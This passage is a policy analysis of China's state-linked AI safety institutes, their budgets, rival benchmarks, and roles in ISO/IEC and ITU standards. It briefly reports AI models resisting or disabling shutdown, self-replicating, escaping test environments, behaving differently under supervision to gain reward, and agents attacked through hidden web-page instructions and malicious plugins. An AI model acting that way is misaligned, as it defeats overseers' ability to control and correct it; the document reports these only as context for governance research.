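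The state also has influence in AIIA through state-owned companies. Luong and Arnold point out that the central government controls who leads the largest strategic ones. They listed China Mobile among AIIA's vice-chairs, and the company is now drafting the mandatory standard for AI agents with CESI and CNCERT.

### Budgets, projects and fees

CAICT's budget has not come to light, but another MIIT institute has published detailed figures. The China Academy of Industrial Internet expected to have 805 million yuan (roughly $110 million) available in 2026:

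| Source of funds | Million yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business income | 545.0 | 67.7% |
| Money carried over from 2025 | 129.5 | 16.1% |
| Savings from income other than state appropriations | 70.9 | 8.8% |
| State budget appropriation | 35.8 | 4.4% |
| Other income | 24.0 | 3.0% |

Excluding carried-over money and savings, business income makes up about 90 percent of the academy's total. The state appropriation fell by almost a quarter from 2025, which the academy attributed to the leadership's instruction to get used to tight budgets. So a ministry can own an institute without directly providing most of its funding. But business income can come from government customers as well as companies, and the total doesn't separate them. CAICT's mix of funding may also be different.

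Ministries can also steer research by choosing which projects to support. In March 2026, an MIIT "key laboratory" at CCID invited outside researchers to work on four projects. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026), the subjects included detecting AI-generated content and using large medical models in compliance with the rules. These two subjects are useful to regulators and industry but don't concern frontier risks.

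Some of the money goes through AIIA to companies. After winning the alliance's 2018 medical AI competition, the start-up iDeepWise received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Arnold note that such sums can be decisive for a young company. Companies hoping for similar awards have a reason to stay on good terms with AIIA, and perhaps to sign its safety commitments.

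CAICT's range of services follows national policy closely. In March 2020 the Politburo Standing Committee called for faster construction of 5G networks, data centres and other "new infrastructure". By April CAICT had compiled a manual of its research and services on that theme, ranging from blockchain to AI, and was offering them to local governments and companies.

CAICT's income from AI safety tests is unknown. If it depends on fees, it has a commercial reason to be lenient, because a company that does badly in public may not come back. Anonymising results reduces that risk, and would also suit MIIT, which wants Chinese products to sell. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the anonymity alone whether CAICT is protecting its customers or following its ministry's wishes.

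### One program, several warnings

The spread of OpenClaw, the program for autonomous agents, in early 2026 gives a rare chance to compare how different parts of the state respond to the same technology. Concordia AI describes what each of them warned about:

| Body | Part of the state | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | MIIT | Security risks in certain versions of the program |
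| CNCERT | CAC | Hidden instructions in web pages, misread requests, malicious plugins and known vulnerabilities |
| Ministry of State Security | Itself | The program's potential to spread misinformation, among other things |

The follow-up work also differed. AIIA focused on cloud providers, collecting good practices and running security tests, while CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. The head of the National Data Administration, an agency under NDRC, cited OpenClaw in arguing that a good agent should tell people honestly about risks.

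The state security ministry's interest in misinformation fits its role. CNCERT's warning is more surprising because it was about computer security, even though CNCERT belongs to the main content regulator, the CAC. CNCERT did this kind of work before it moved from MIIT to the CAC in 2018, and the move doesn't seem to have changed its specialism. Outsiders may therefore learn more about an institute's research from its staff and past work than from the name of its ministry.

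### What institutes publish

CAICT's January 2026 safety governance report opens with the State Council's "AI Plus" plan. This suits MIIT's interest in growth, but it doesn't prove that the ministry edited the analysis, and in the same month CAICT was also writing about models that resist shutdown.

No public evidence shows a ministry blocking or rewriting a safety evaluation. That is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders wouldn't normally hear about an unpublished report. The critical findings that were published are more reassuring. CAICT's grades for coding models and the Shanghai laboratory's self-replication results both reflected badly on leading Chinese companies. In early 2026, CAICT also reported that many agents running on users' own devices struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, although they rarely produced harmful content.

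Scholars at state institutions have gone further and proposed new legal duties. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, wants foundation model developers to monitor and assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Another group at the China University of Political Science and Law called for frontier safety standards and accountability for extreme risks, and state media shared its article widely. These scholars were free to ask for more than the government requires, though Concordia AI doubts that anyone can yet predict whether China will pass a general AI law.

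In all these examples, institutes criticise companies or recommend new rules, but do not accuse a ministry of failing to act or question whether the CAC's political tests divert effort from more serious dangers. They seem to have considerable freedom to report technical problems but less to challenge the agencies responsible for solving them. This inference rests on a small number of publications, and researchers may make such criticisms privately.

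Governments elsewhere influence their safety institutes too. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety", and the UK replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. In 2025 Singer and colleagues listed the American body's uncertain future, and an administration more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, among the obstacles to cooperation with CnAISDA. The American centre also evaluates Chinese models while its government competes with China. Western institutes work alongside more independent evaluators, journalists and legislators who can publicly contest what they do, and this sets them apart from CAICT more than its state ownership does.

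### Rivalry between testing bodies

In 2024 *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI each worked on research, standards and international cooperation. The field has since become more crowded, and some of the new competition is within MIIT.

In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another MIIT institute, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. The centre said that current frameworks don't meet complex governance needs and that industry requires a standardised testing platform (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). CAICT had released the second version of its own benchmark five months earlier, so the centre's statement was at least an indirect criticism of a sister institute.

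The new benchmark will have six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services. Coincidence is not the most likely explanation. If the lists are the same, an MIIT institute is building a test around the criteria that support the CAC's review. The CAC would then set the requirements for companies, and MIIT's institutes would compete to help companies meet them.

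This arrangement gives companies little commercial reason to test for loss of control. The new centre's six dimensions don't mention loss of control or weapons, whereas CAICT's benchmark now nominally includes loss of control and dangerous misuse. A company that mainly wants approval to launch may prefer the centre's narrower test.

Local governments are competing as well. The Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center opened on 1 March 2026 to test data and AI security, assess risks and develop standards. Its main purpose is to support a digital security pilot zone in Mentougou, a district in western Beijing that is promoting itself as an "AI Valley". Beijing-AISI already assesses safety and ethics for the city. The district's economic bureau supplied the announcement of the new centre, which looks more like local industrial policy than an attempt to build a national evaluator.

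The rivalry between the CAC and MIIT is harder to see because their institutes work together inside TC260. MIIT's side moved first on AI agents, when AIIA got 13 companies to sign safety commitments in early February 2026. The CAC's side obtained a stronger measure in June, when SAC approved the drafting of a mandatory agent standard.

Competition could improve testing if institutes shared enough of their methods for others to find mistakes. Otherwise, having several benchmarks mainly lets companies choose among certificates, and a strict tester may lose business to a more lenient one.

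### Is the Shanghai maturity model becoming a national standard?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's Safety Capability Maturity Model offers the best chance to trace an idea from an institute into national rules. A maturity model grades how well developed an organisation's procedures are, usually on a scale of several levels. A company at the lowest level might handle safety problems only after users complain, while one at the highest would have trained staff, regular tests and a record of correcting failures.

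Xu Jia presented the laboratory's model at CnAISDA's July 2026 workshop. More than three months earlier, TC260 had named "AI security capability maturity assessment" as one of its priorities for the year. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the English titles of the model and the TC260 priority could easily translate the same phrase. Zhou Bowen leads both the laboratory and WG9, so he could have brought one project into the other.

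The laboratory has also helped write standards. The preface to TC260's February 2024 requirements for generative AI services lists it among the drafters, along with CESI, CNCERT, Zhongguancun Laboratory and Zhejiang University. The laboratory is a plausible source of the document's language on long-term risks, but the list doesn't show who wrote which part.

The two maturity projects may not be the same. I-AIIG doesn't mention TC260 or WG9 in its account of Xu's talk. The standard was also at the drafting stage by spring, before that talk, so the laboratory may have been adapting an existing TC260 project instead of supplying a new one.

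CAICT is another possible source of the subject, since Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of WG9 and could have proposed it as easily as Zhou. CAICT also leads a maturity standard for governing the risks of AI models, which has five levels and covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Efficient Ops' *How China's AI Model Risk Governance Maturity Model Shapes Enterprise Compliance*. Efficient Ops is an industry website and a fairly weak source.

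The link between the laboratory's model and the TC260 standard is therefore plausible but unproven. The final standard should make the link clearer, since TC260 names the organisations that draft its documents. If the Shanghai laboratory leads the list and the levels match Xu's model, the idea will have moved from a research institute into a national standard. If CAICT, MIIT's institute, leads the list, it more likely brought its own existing work to the committee.

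Even a confirmed link would have limited importance for frontier risk, because a maturity assessment examines a company's procedures and need not measure what its models can do. A well-organised company could reach the top level with a model that gives useful help to someone building a weapon, unless the standard requires the company to test for that danger and withhold any model that fails.

### Did experts change the leadership's mind?

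Institutions can gain influence through standards committees or through direct contact with the Party's leaders. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and proposed systems for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response.

Singer and colleagues took the speech as a sign that the experts behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk was more confident, noting that Xi's words resembled the early-warning proposal CnAISDA had made in Paris ten weeks before. The experts had access to the leadership. Xue Lan had lectured at three earlier study sessions, and Xi had sent Andrew Yao a personal letter of praise. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence.

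The way study sessions work weakens this evidence. Party officials choose lecturers whose views suit the leader's priorities, then work on the text with them. One professor who spoke in 2013 prepared for more than three months, and a lecture can have up to three rehearsals. Xi may therefore have chosen cautious experts because he was already concerned. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees a larger role for experts. He describes the sessions as a chance for them to inform leaders and for Xi to signal his preferences to the bureaucracy.

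The 2025 lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialises in computer vision. AI Safety in China noted that the official account avoided specifically mentioning generative AI or artificial general intelligence. Most of Xi's message was about self-reliance and practical applications, as the headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) shows. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are also ordinary terms in Chinese emergency management, the subject of Xue's own lecture in 2019. Xue could have suggested applying them to AI, but many other officials could have suggested it too.

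DeepSeek's success could explain the timing more simply. If officials began organising the session in January 2025, when the company was attracting attention from the top of the Party, three months of preparation would end in April. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument, that Chinese policy moves back and forth between control and growth as leaders' view of the country's technology and economy changes. On this account, a more confident leadership would feel able to discuss risk, whatever the experts advised.

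An expert's idea can change by the time it reaches senior leaders. Xue was the lead author of a report that called AI *safety* a "global public good", meaning that everyone gains when someone reduces a shared danger. Xi said that *AI* could be an "international public good", in a passage about helping developing countries use it. If Xi's speechwriters borrowed the phrase, they turned an argument for reducing risk into one for spreading the technology.

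In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger warning. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals humans don't expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The warning was deliberate, since *Qiushi*'s website ran the same passage again on 27 November.

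The essay is good evidence that such concerns are now acceptable in the Party's most official writing. However, Qing Yuan cites no Chinese test or researcher for the warning, so the essay is weak evidence of influence by particular institutes. Xi had already spoken about loss of control in July, and Qing Yuan treats that speech as a guide. The escapes from test environments at American companies that summer had also given Chinese officials concrete examples without help from domestic experts. The timing may have mattered too, since the essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

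The recommendations in Qing Yuan's essay are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits and AI that stays under human control, but proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay doesn't call for slower development. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) recounts that in September the foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals to slow down as "fearmongering", and state media called them a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that month that Beijing worried less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

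The safety-minded experts probably helped supply the terms leaders use to discuss frontier risk, and given their access, they may plausibly have influenced Xi's thinking somewhat. But leaders have adopted the parts of the experts' message that fit existing policy, such as monitoring and human control, and rejected a slowdown. Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that academic debate had little effect on policymaking, which is still more accurate for the binding rules than for the speeches.

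Official language can still have practical effects later. In 2021 MIIT issued policy guidance on blockchain that quoted Xi's remarks at a study session two years earlier. A similar document on AI that funded or legally required loss-of-control testing would be much better evidence of influence than another warning. The evidence would be stronger still if the document named the institute whose work it relied on.

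## Chinese participation in ISO/IEC and ITU standards

Several of the institutions that write China's domestic AI standards also work on international ones. Engineers from companies such as Alibaba lead projects, while MIIT and its institutes set targets and organise delegations. Chinese experts led work on six of the first 32 documents from the main international committee on AI, which makes China an important but not dominant member.

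### Who votes in each system

ISO and IEC publish voluntary standards for most industries. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has an AI subcommittee called SC 42. China's domestic committee TC28/SC42 takes its number from this subcommittee. Each member country's national standards body casts one vote in SC 42, and companies take part by sending experts through these bodies. In September 2024 SC 42 had at least 40 voting members and 25 observers, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024).

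The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states. Its standards branch, ITU-T, works through study groups on subjects such as security and multimedia. Companies can also join and submit proposals under their own names.

| Stage | ISO/IEC SC 42 | ITU-T study group |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or SC 42 itself proposes a project and names a leader | A government or member company submits a written contribution |
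| Decision to start | Two-thirds of countries voting yes or no must agree, and at least five must commit experts | Members agree by consensus to add a work item |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group revise the text | Members send further contributions, and an editor combines them |
| Approval | Two-thirds again, for a technical specification | Usually a four-week comment period; if a dispute reaches a meeting, two opposing governments can block the text |
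| Approval on policy or regulatory subjects | No separate route | 70 percent of the governments that reply must support considering the text, and a single government can then block it at the meeting |

If 10 of 40 voting members abstain on a new SC 42 project, 20 of the other 30 must vote in favour for it to be approved. China has one vote, so any project it proposes needs wide foreign support.

A delegation has the most influence when work on a standard begins, because it can write the outline and nominate the project leader. Later, the convenor who chairs a working group judges whether its experts agree. At the ITU, a large delegation can also supply much of the text, because members build standards from written contributions. China is known for sending the largest delegation to the ITU's study groups, according to *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*.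 Huawei has reportedly introduced some 2,000 proposals on subjects including 5G, cybersecurity and AI, though that figure doesn't show how many became standards.

### Who represents China

SAC casts China's vote in ISO and IEC, but CESI, an MIIT institute, organises much of the country's participation. CESI runs the secretariat of TC28/SC42, the "mirror committee" that follows the work of JTC 1/SC 42 and brings Chinese experts together. Its parent committee, TC28, mirrors JTC 1. MIIT administers TC28 and guides it jointly with SAC, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). At the Standards Week, an MIIT official told experts on AI agents to align with international standards and to promote Chinese ones globally.

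TC260 handles cybersecurity separately. In spring 2026 it set up a study group, SG1, to follow international cybersecurity standards, compare them with Chinese ones and help prepare China's proposals. According to SESEC, the group's chair is Lin Ning, a senior expert at CESI. TC260, which is led by a CAC official, therefore relies on an expert from an MIIT institute for its international work.

MIIT represents the Chinese government at the ITU, with technical support from CAICT. State-owned China Telecom and companies such as Huawei and ZTE submit their own proposals.

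CESI's vice president, Fan Kefeng, led a Chinese delegation of 29 from industry, universities and institutes to a JTC 1 meeting in Chengdu in November 2025. SESEC, drawing on a Chinese source, reports that the delegation "successfully fulfilled all its participation tasks", which suggests that it arrived with a list of aims. One result was a new group on neuromorphic computing (computers modelled on the brain), with a Chinese convenor. JTC 1's own record, *JTC 1 Plenary 10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025), confirms this. The group's job is only to analyse an existing report and make recommendations. Other countries also prepare for these meetings, so the apparent list of aims is evidence of coordination but not of anything improper.

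### How much of the work China leads

The figures for China's share of SC 42's work come from different dates, so some comparisons are approximate. The Chinese totals are from SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The figures for October 2024 are counts from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

| Measure | China | All of SC 42 |
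|---|---|---|
| Documents published by September 2024 | 6 | 32 |
| Projects in development | 5 (December 2025) | 44 (September 2024) |
| Experts | Over 100 (December 2025) | Over 800 (September 2024) |
| Convenors, October 2024 | 1 | 12 |
| Editors re-appointed, October 2024 | 2 | 27 |
| New proposals sent to a ballot, October 2024 | 1 | 6 |

China led 19 percent of the published documents but had a smaller share on most other measures. Germany, Japan and the UK each had four of the re-appointed editors, and India led three of the six new proposals. However, one meeting is a small sample, and the list of editors covers only re-appointments.

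China has since gained at least one senior post. By December 2025, according to SESEC, Chinese experts convened two of SC 42's five main working groups, on data and on computational methods. The most senior positions are still American. The US standards body ANSI runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

MIIT's 2024 guidelines for AI standards, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), call for China to take part in at least 20 international standards and produce at least 50 national and industry standards by 2026. The international target is easy to meet because participation can mean anything from leading a project to sending one expert. Meeting it would be weak evidence that other countries use the resulting standards.

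China's domestic standards programme is much larger than its international work. By December 2025 China had planned 344 national and industry AI standards, 64 more than in July. The guidelines also focus mainly on industry, which fits MIIT's role. International work also has wider political backing. SESEC's *China AI Policies and Standardizations* (2025) summarises the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025, as seeking global consensus on standards through ITU-T and ISO/IEC.

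China has been slower to adopt SC 42's standards at home. By July 2025 it had adopted two, on terminology and on management systems, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). More often, Chinese drafters borrow part of an international standard. GB/T 46347-2025, a Chinese standard on managing AI risks, follows the risk management process in ISO/IEC 23894 but has its own method for grading risks. Such borrowing makes Chinese and foreign practice more similar but does not make a certificate from one system valid in the other.

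### A Chinese-led standard on controlling AI

ISO/IEC TS 8200 is the Chinese-led project most relevant to loss of control over AI. SC 42 published it in April 2024, with Xiaoqi Cao of China as project editor. It covers "controllability", meaning how a person or another outside agent can take control of an automated AI system.

For a supervisor to take over from a warehouse robot working by itself, the supervisor must be able to see what the robot is doing (its "state"). The designers must have decided when a handover is possible and estimated the losses an interruption would cause. They also need a way to test the handover and a plan in case the robot or the supervisor is uncertain about what is happening.

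The wording became softer during the project. The original is on BSI's page *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, where the British standards body invited comments on the proposal. The final wording is in ISO/IEC's 2024 publication of the same title.

| Subject | Proposal | Published introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing points for a handover | Designers "should" consider them | Designers "can" consider them |
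| Ease of handover | It "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits | "Ideally", it happens within reasonable limits |
| Testing | The effectiveness of control "needs to be tested" | It "can be tested" |
| People at risk | End-users | Users and other persons |
| Who takes control | A human or another external agent | The same, with a note that the text does not presuppose who or what is in charge |

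These changes don't prove that other countries weakened a strict Chinese proposal, because ISO's drafting rules keep requirements out of introductions. The published standard has a separate clause of requirements, including some for systems that keep learning after release, along with levels of controllability and examples of how to document tests. The scope barely changed, so the Chinese side got the standard it had proposed, with more detail and broader protection for people other than users.

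TS 8200 looks like ordinary engineering work. Its main weakness is that the proposal attributed difficult handovers to uncertainty on either side and did not cover an AI system that resists one, as in TC260's later example of a model that disabled its shutdown script. Even so, the requirement for an observable state would be useful for China's planned agent standard, because a supervisor has to know that an agent has started a dangerous action to stop it in time.

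### A proposal on the risks of generative AI

A later Chinese project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, deals with frontier risk more directly. SAC's proposal form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, is dated 8 April 2024 and names Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. An outline followed in June. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 then became the formal proposer and put the project to a ballot from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025, with Qing An still the proposed leader.

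The project went to SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, whose convenor, David Filip, is from Ireland. The Chinese side therefore leads the drafting but does not chair the group that has to agree on the text. The group was due to send a committee draft to member countries in August 2025, but the ballot on that draft did not begin until 8 May 2026, according to ISS's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026), a project page from Serbia's standards body. The original target for publication was January 2027.

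The June 2024 outline sets eight objectives for developers and users, and two of them cover severe risks:

- Human autonomy includes avoiding "uncontrollable model autonomy". One example is a model that behaves differently when people are supervising it in order to earn higher rewards.
- Avoiding catastrophic threats includes considering whether a model makes it easier to obtain information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks.

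In May 2024, between SAC's proposal and this outline, TC260 published the draft national standard from which it had dropped long-term risks. The contrast may be explained by the fact that different committees were responsible for the two texts, and that guidance is easier to write than criteria for a regulator's review. But the representation view also predicts it.

The outline also gives some support to the control view. Under "accuracy", the drafters wrote that generated content should "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". Chinese internet regulation uses similar language about mainstream values. In an international standard, each government could use the phrase to treat political conformity as a measure of accuracy. The phrase was still in the outline that accompanied the 2024 ballot. The scope has not changed from SAC's proposal to the committee draft, so whether the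 published text keeps this phrase will be the main evidence of how far other countries can change a Chinese project.

China leads the TS 25568 project but doesn't plan to adopt the document unchanged. In December 2025, members of TC28/SC42 discussed a national standard on the same subject. The national standard's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also work on TS 25568 and started from its framework. But an Alibaba Cloud expert told the meeting that the technical specifications in TS 25568 were unlikely to apply directly in China. SESEC expects the national standard to differ too much to count even as a modified adoption.

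Many Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard before the international one, to give China an early regulatory framework and a "first-mover advantage". Publishing first would let Chinese companies try out the guidance sooner, but it would also weaken the case for a common international standard, since foreign companies in China might have to follow different guidance from what their own experts had helped to write.

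### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and surveillance of cities and vehicles. Human rights campaigners objected that the proposals were more like policy recommendations than technical standards, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019).

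An ITU text with policy or regulatory implications, such as advice to a city on where to use cameras, should go through a slower approval route, where one government can block it. A purely technical text, such as one defining an image format or a way to measure recognition errors, can pass after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a serious objection. A text with policy implications can also pass this way if members treat it as purely technical.

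The ITU's standards are voluntary, but developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Some of these countries also buy infrastructure and surveillance technology from China. A company that has written its own product's features into a standard then has an advantage over competitors.

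The Western presence at the ITU is weaker. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* notes that European and North American companies participate heavily in other bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force and 3GPP, which sets mobile network standards. Part of China's influence at the ITU may therefore come from its competitors' choice to work elsewhere.

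But submitting many contributions doesn't guarantee that they will be adopted. Around the same time, Huawei and its partners proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and internet engineers strongly opposed it, partly because they feared it would give states more control over networks. The ITU did not adopt the proposal.

The ITU is also working on generative AI. In December 2025, its security study group told SC 42 about a new project on protecting data throughout the life of a generative AI system (ITU, *LS/o on new work item of X.sg-GenAId*, 2025). Such notices help the two organisations avoid duplicating work. Because their work overlaps, any country that can't win enough support for a subject in one organisation can pursue it in the other.

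### How far the state coordinates the work

MIIT sets the target for international standards, administers the committee that mirrors JTC 1 and oversees the institute that leads the delegation. Some local governments also subsidise organisations that lead international standards. These subsidies can bring in good engineers who would otherwise lack the time or money to take part, but they can also encourage companies to submit weak proposals for the reward.

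Evidence that Chinese members vote together is mixed. The best-known case comes from 3GPP, where companies vote individually. In 2018 Lenovo faced a public backlash in China for having supported a rival to Huawei's technology in an earlier vote on 5G. The backlash shows that Chinese companies can come under pressure to act as a bloc, although Lenovo had not done so in that vote.

Chinese companies can't give China extra votes in SC 42, so a voting bloc would need other governments or their standards bodies. The October 2024 resolutions show no obvious sign of such a bloc, though they record only objections and abstentions. The UK and the US objected to China's proposal for a standard way to describe machine learning models, and seven countries abstained. The proposal still went to a ballot and was an approved project by December 2025.

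Those objections don't look like a campaign against China either. An Indian-led proposal on the reliability of AI systems drew three objections, and another on the quality of AI-generated data drew four. The UK objected to six resolutions at the meeting, most of them unrelated to China, while China objected to none.

These limits apply even to experts who hold senior posts. A Chinese expert, Yu Yuntao, chairs JTC 1's subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces. Japan, the US and the UK questioned in Chengdu how much the subcommittee should cover, and JTC 1 asked it to report by May 2026 on changes to its scope.

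On this evidence, China's work in SC 42 is mostly technical, which fits the capacity view. State planning affects which subjects China pursues and how many people it sends, but drafts have to satisfy experts from countries that can vote against them. The evidence for the control view is stronger at the ITU, where surveillance companies can propose standards directly and some of the likely users are governments. The representation view best explains why the Chinese account of the Chengdu meeting mostly lists posts, approved projects and speaking roles, with little about the problems the resulting standards would solve.

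### The 2026 forum and mutual recognition

On 17 July 2026, CESI hosted a standards forum at WAIC in Shanghai. The guests included an MIIT vice minister, the UN official Amandeep Singh Gill, and representatives of European, British and Russian organisations. According to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026), CESI and its partners released or launched several projects:

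| Project | Partners named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| QiuSuo AI Benchmark Suite 2.0, international version | China's National Health Commission, state-owned companies, Huawei and Baidu | Compare AI systems and promote mutual recognition of test results |
| Guidelines on industrial robots that use AI | BSI and the Russian Academy of Sciences | Cover planning, cooperation between agents, functional safety and ethics |
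| Standards for connecting AI agents, in Chinese and English | Peking University and Chinese industry | Let agents identify each other and work together |
| Partnership on trustworthy AI | UNIDO's industrial AI alliance, the German testing company TÜV SÜD and Microsoft China | Explore standards for AI services |

TC28/SC42 developed the agent standards as Chinese guidance documents, a non-binding grade that SESEC says increasingly leads to formal national standards. CESI then published an English version with open-source code, designed to work with existing global protocols. If foreign developers use the code because it is good, China will gain influence without winning a vote in ISO/IEC SC 42 or the ITU.

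Mutual recognition of test results between countries would go further, because a company could have a model tested in Shanghai and use the certificate in London without paying for another test. Participants in the forum agreed to explore this, but reported no agreement on which tests or laboratories to accept. They also called for respecting differences in national development contexts, which would let each country keep its own requirements.

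Two countries could fairly easily accept each other's measurements of computing speed, and each other's cyberattack test results if both used the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. Content tests are harder, because an answer about Chinese politics that a CAC review counts as correct might count as misinformation in Europe. Mutual recognition would therefore have to separate frontier risk from content security, which the term *anquan* often combines.

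The QiuSuo suite covers computing power, language models, agents and robots. That range is useful to industrial buyers, but none of the named subjects is a frontier risk. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the main European committee on AI standards, made a similarly commercial proposal at the forum for a quality index with about 20 indicators that would help buyers compare AI products for a particular use.

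Singapore has taken a more neutral approach by proposing an international standard on how to test generative AI systems. SC 42 members discussed the proposal at their April 2026 plenary, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. More than 35 national bodies were due to attend, including those of China and the US. A method these countries drafted together would be a better basis for recognising each other's results than a benchmark that CESI and Chinese companies control, especially if governments used the results to decide whether a dangerous model could be released.

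## How foreign governments and researchers work with these bodies

Foreign researchers regularly meet people from China's state-affiliated institutions and have written at least one major report with them. But no foreign government is known to have worked with one of these institutions to test a model for frontier risk, or to accept the institutions' test results in place of its own.

| Depth of contact | Documented case | Chinese side |
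|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | Red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2024 | Senior scientists, signing as individuals |
| Expert dialogue | Meeting with the Safe AI Forum at Tsinghua, March 2026 | CnAISDA and CAICT |
| Joint report | World Internet Conference report on AI governance, November 2025 | Beijing-AISI, with contributors from CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
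| Joint testing | None known for frontier risk | None |
| Recognition of each other's results | None known | None |

### Statements, dialogues and reports

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Participants agreed in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its developers. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua, have signed the dialogues' statements on red lines, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Their signatures don't commit any ministry, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested for several of the same behaviours, and TC260 described them in its framework.

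Chinese experts also advised on the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025. Zeng Yi sat on its panel of government nominees, and Yao and Zhang were senior advisers. Concordia AI reported that in May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited the International AI Safety Report when it argued that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems. Shared reviews can give Chinese and foreign officials some of the same evidence, even if they never meet.

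Unofficial dialogues can also produce agreed texts. Former officials and experts from the United States and China met in Beijing in October 2025 for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, and published the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held talks in Shanghai and Beijing on loss of control over AI. Kelly argues in *Ahead of Beijing* that if Americans stay away, others will build the frameworks without them.

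The closest collaboration on written work is at the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its founders include CNCERT, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng Yi leads its AI safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the two led its November 2025 report on a global framework for AI safety. The conference credits contributors from CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and from universities in Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil.

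However, all 14 people in the writing group worked for Chinese institutions or the conference itself. The text also supports several Chinese policies. It puts the UN at the centre of AI governance and criticises "export controls and technological blockades". A foreign co-leader and dozens of foreign and Chinese contributors make such a text more persuasive abroad, which fits the representation view. The co-leader and contributors also had a chance to influence the text, although the credits don't show who changed what.

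The programme's next report is more relevant to frontier risk. More than 50 experts, including people from CAICT, the OECD, UNESCO, Huawei and MiniMax, discussed its outline in March 2026. The World Internet Conference planned to release the findings at its 2026 summit in Wuzhen and to follow them with annual reports. Comparing how countries understand a risk is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to run tests or accept tests run by others.

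### Joint testing without China

China remains outside the international network of safety institutes. In one joint exercise, the network's members tested how safely AI agents behaved in different languages. UK AISI reports that agents passed about 40 percent of the English tests overall. The two models' best results in any language were about 57 and 35 percent, compared with about 99 percent in an earlier exercise on conversation. The exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

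China's absence makes this testing harder, because testers need native speakers to judge whether a refusal in another language is clear or an answer is harmful. Chinese institutes could provide such speakers, and they would learn how other testers score difficult cases.

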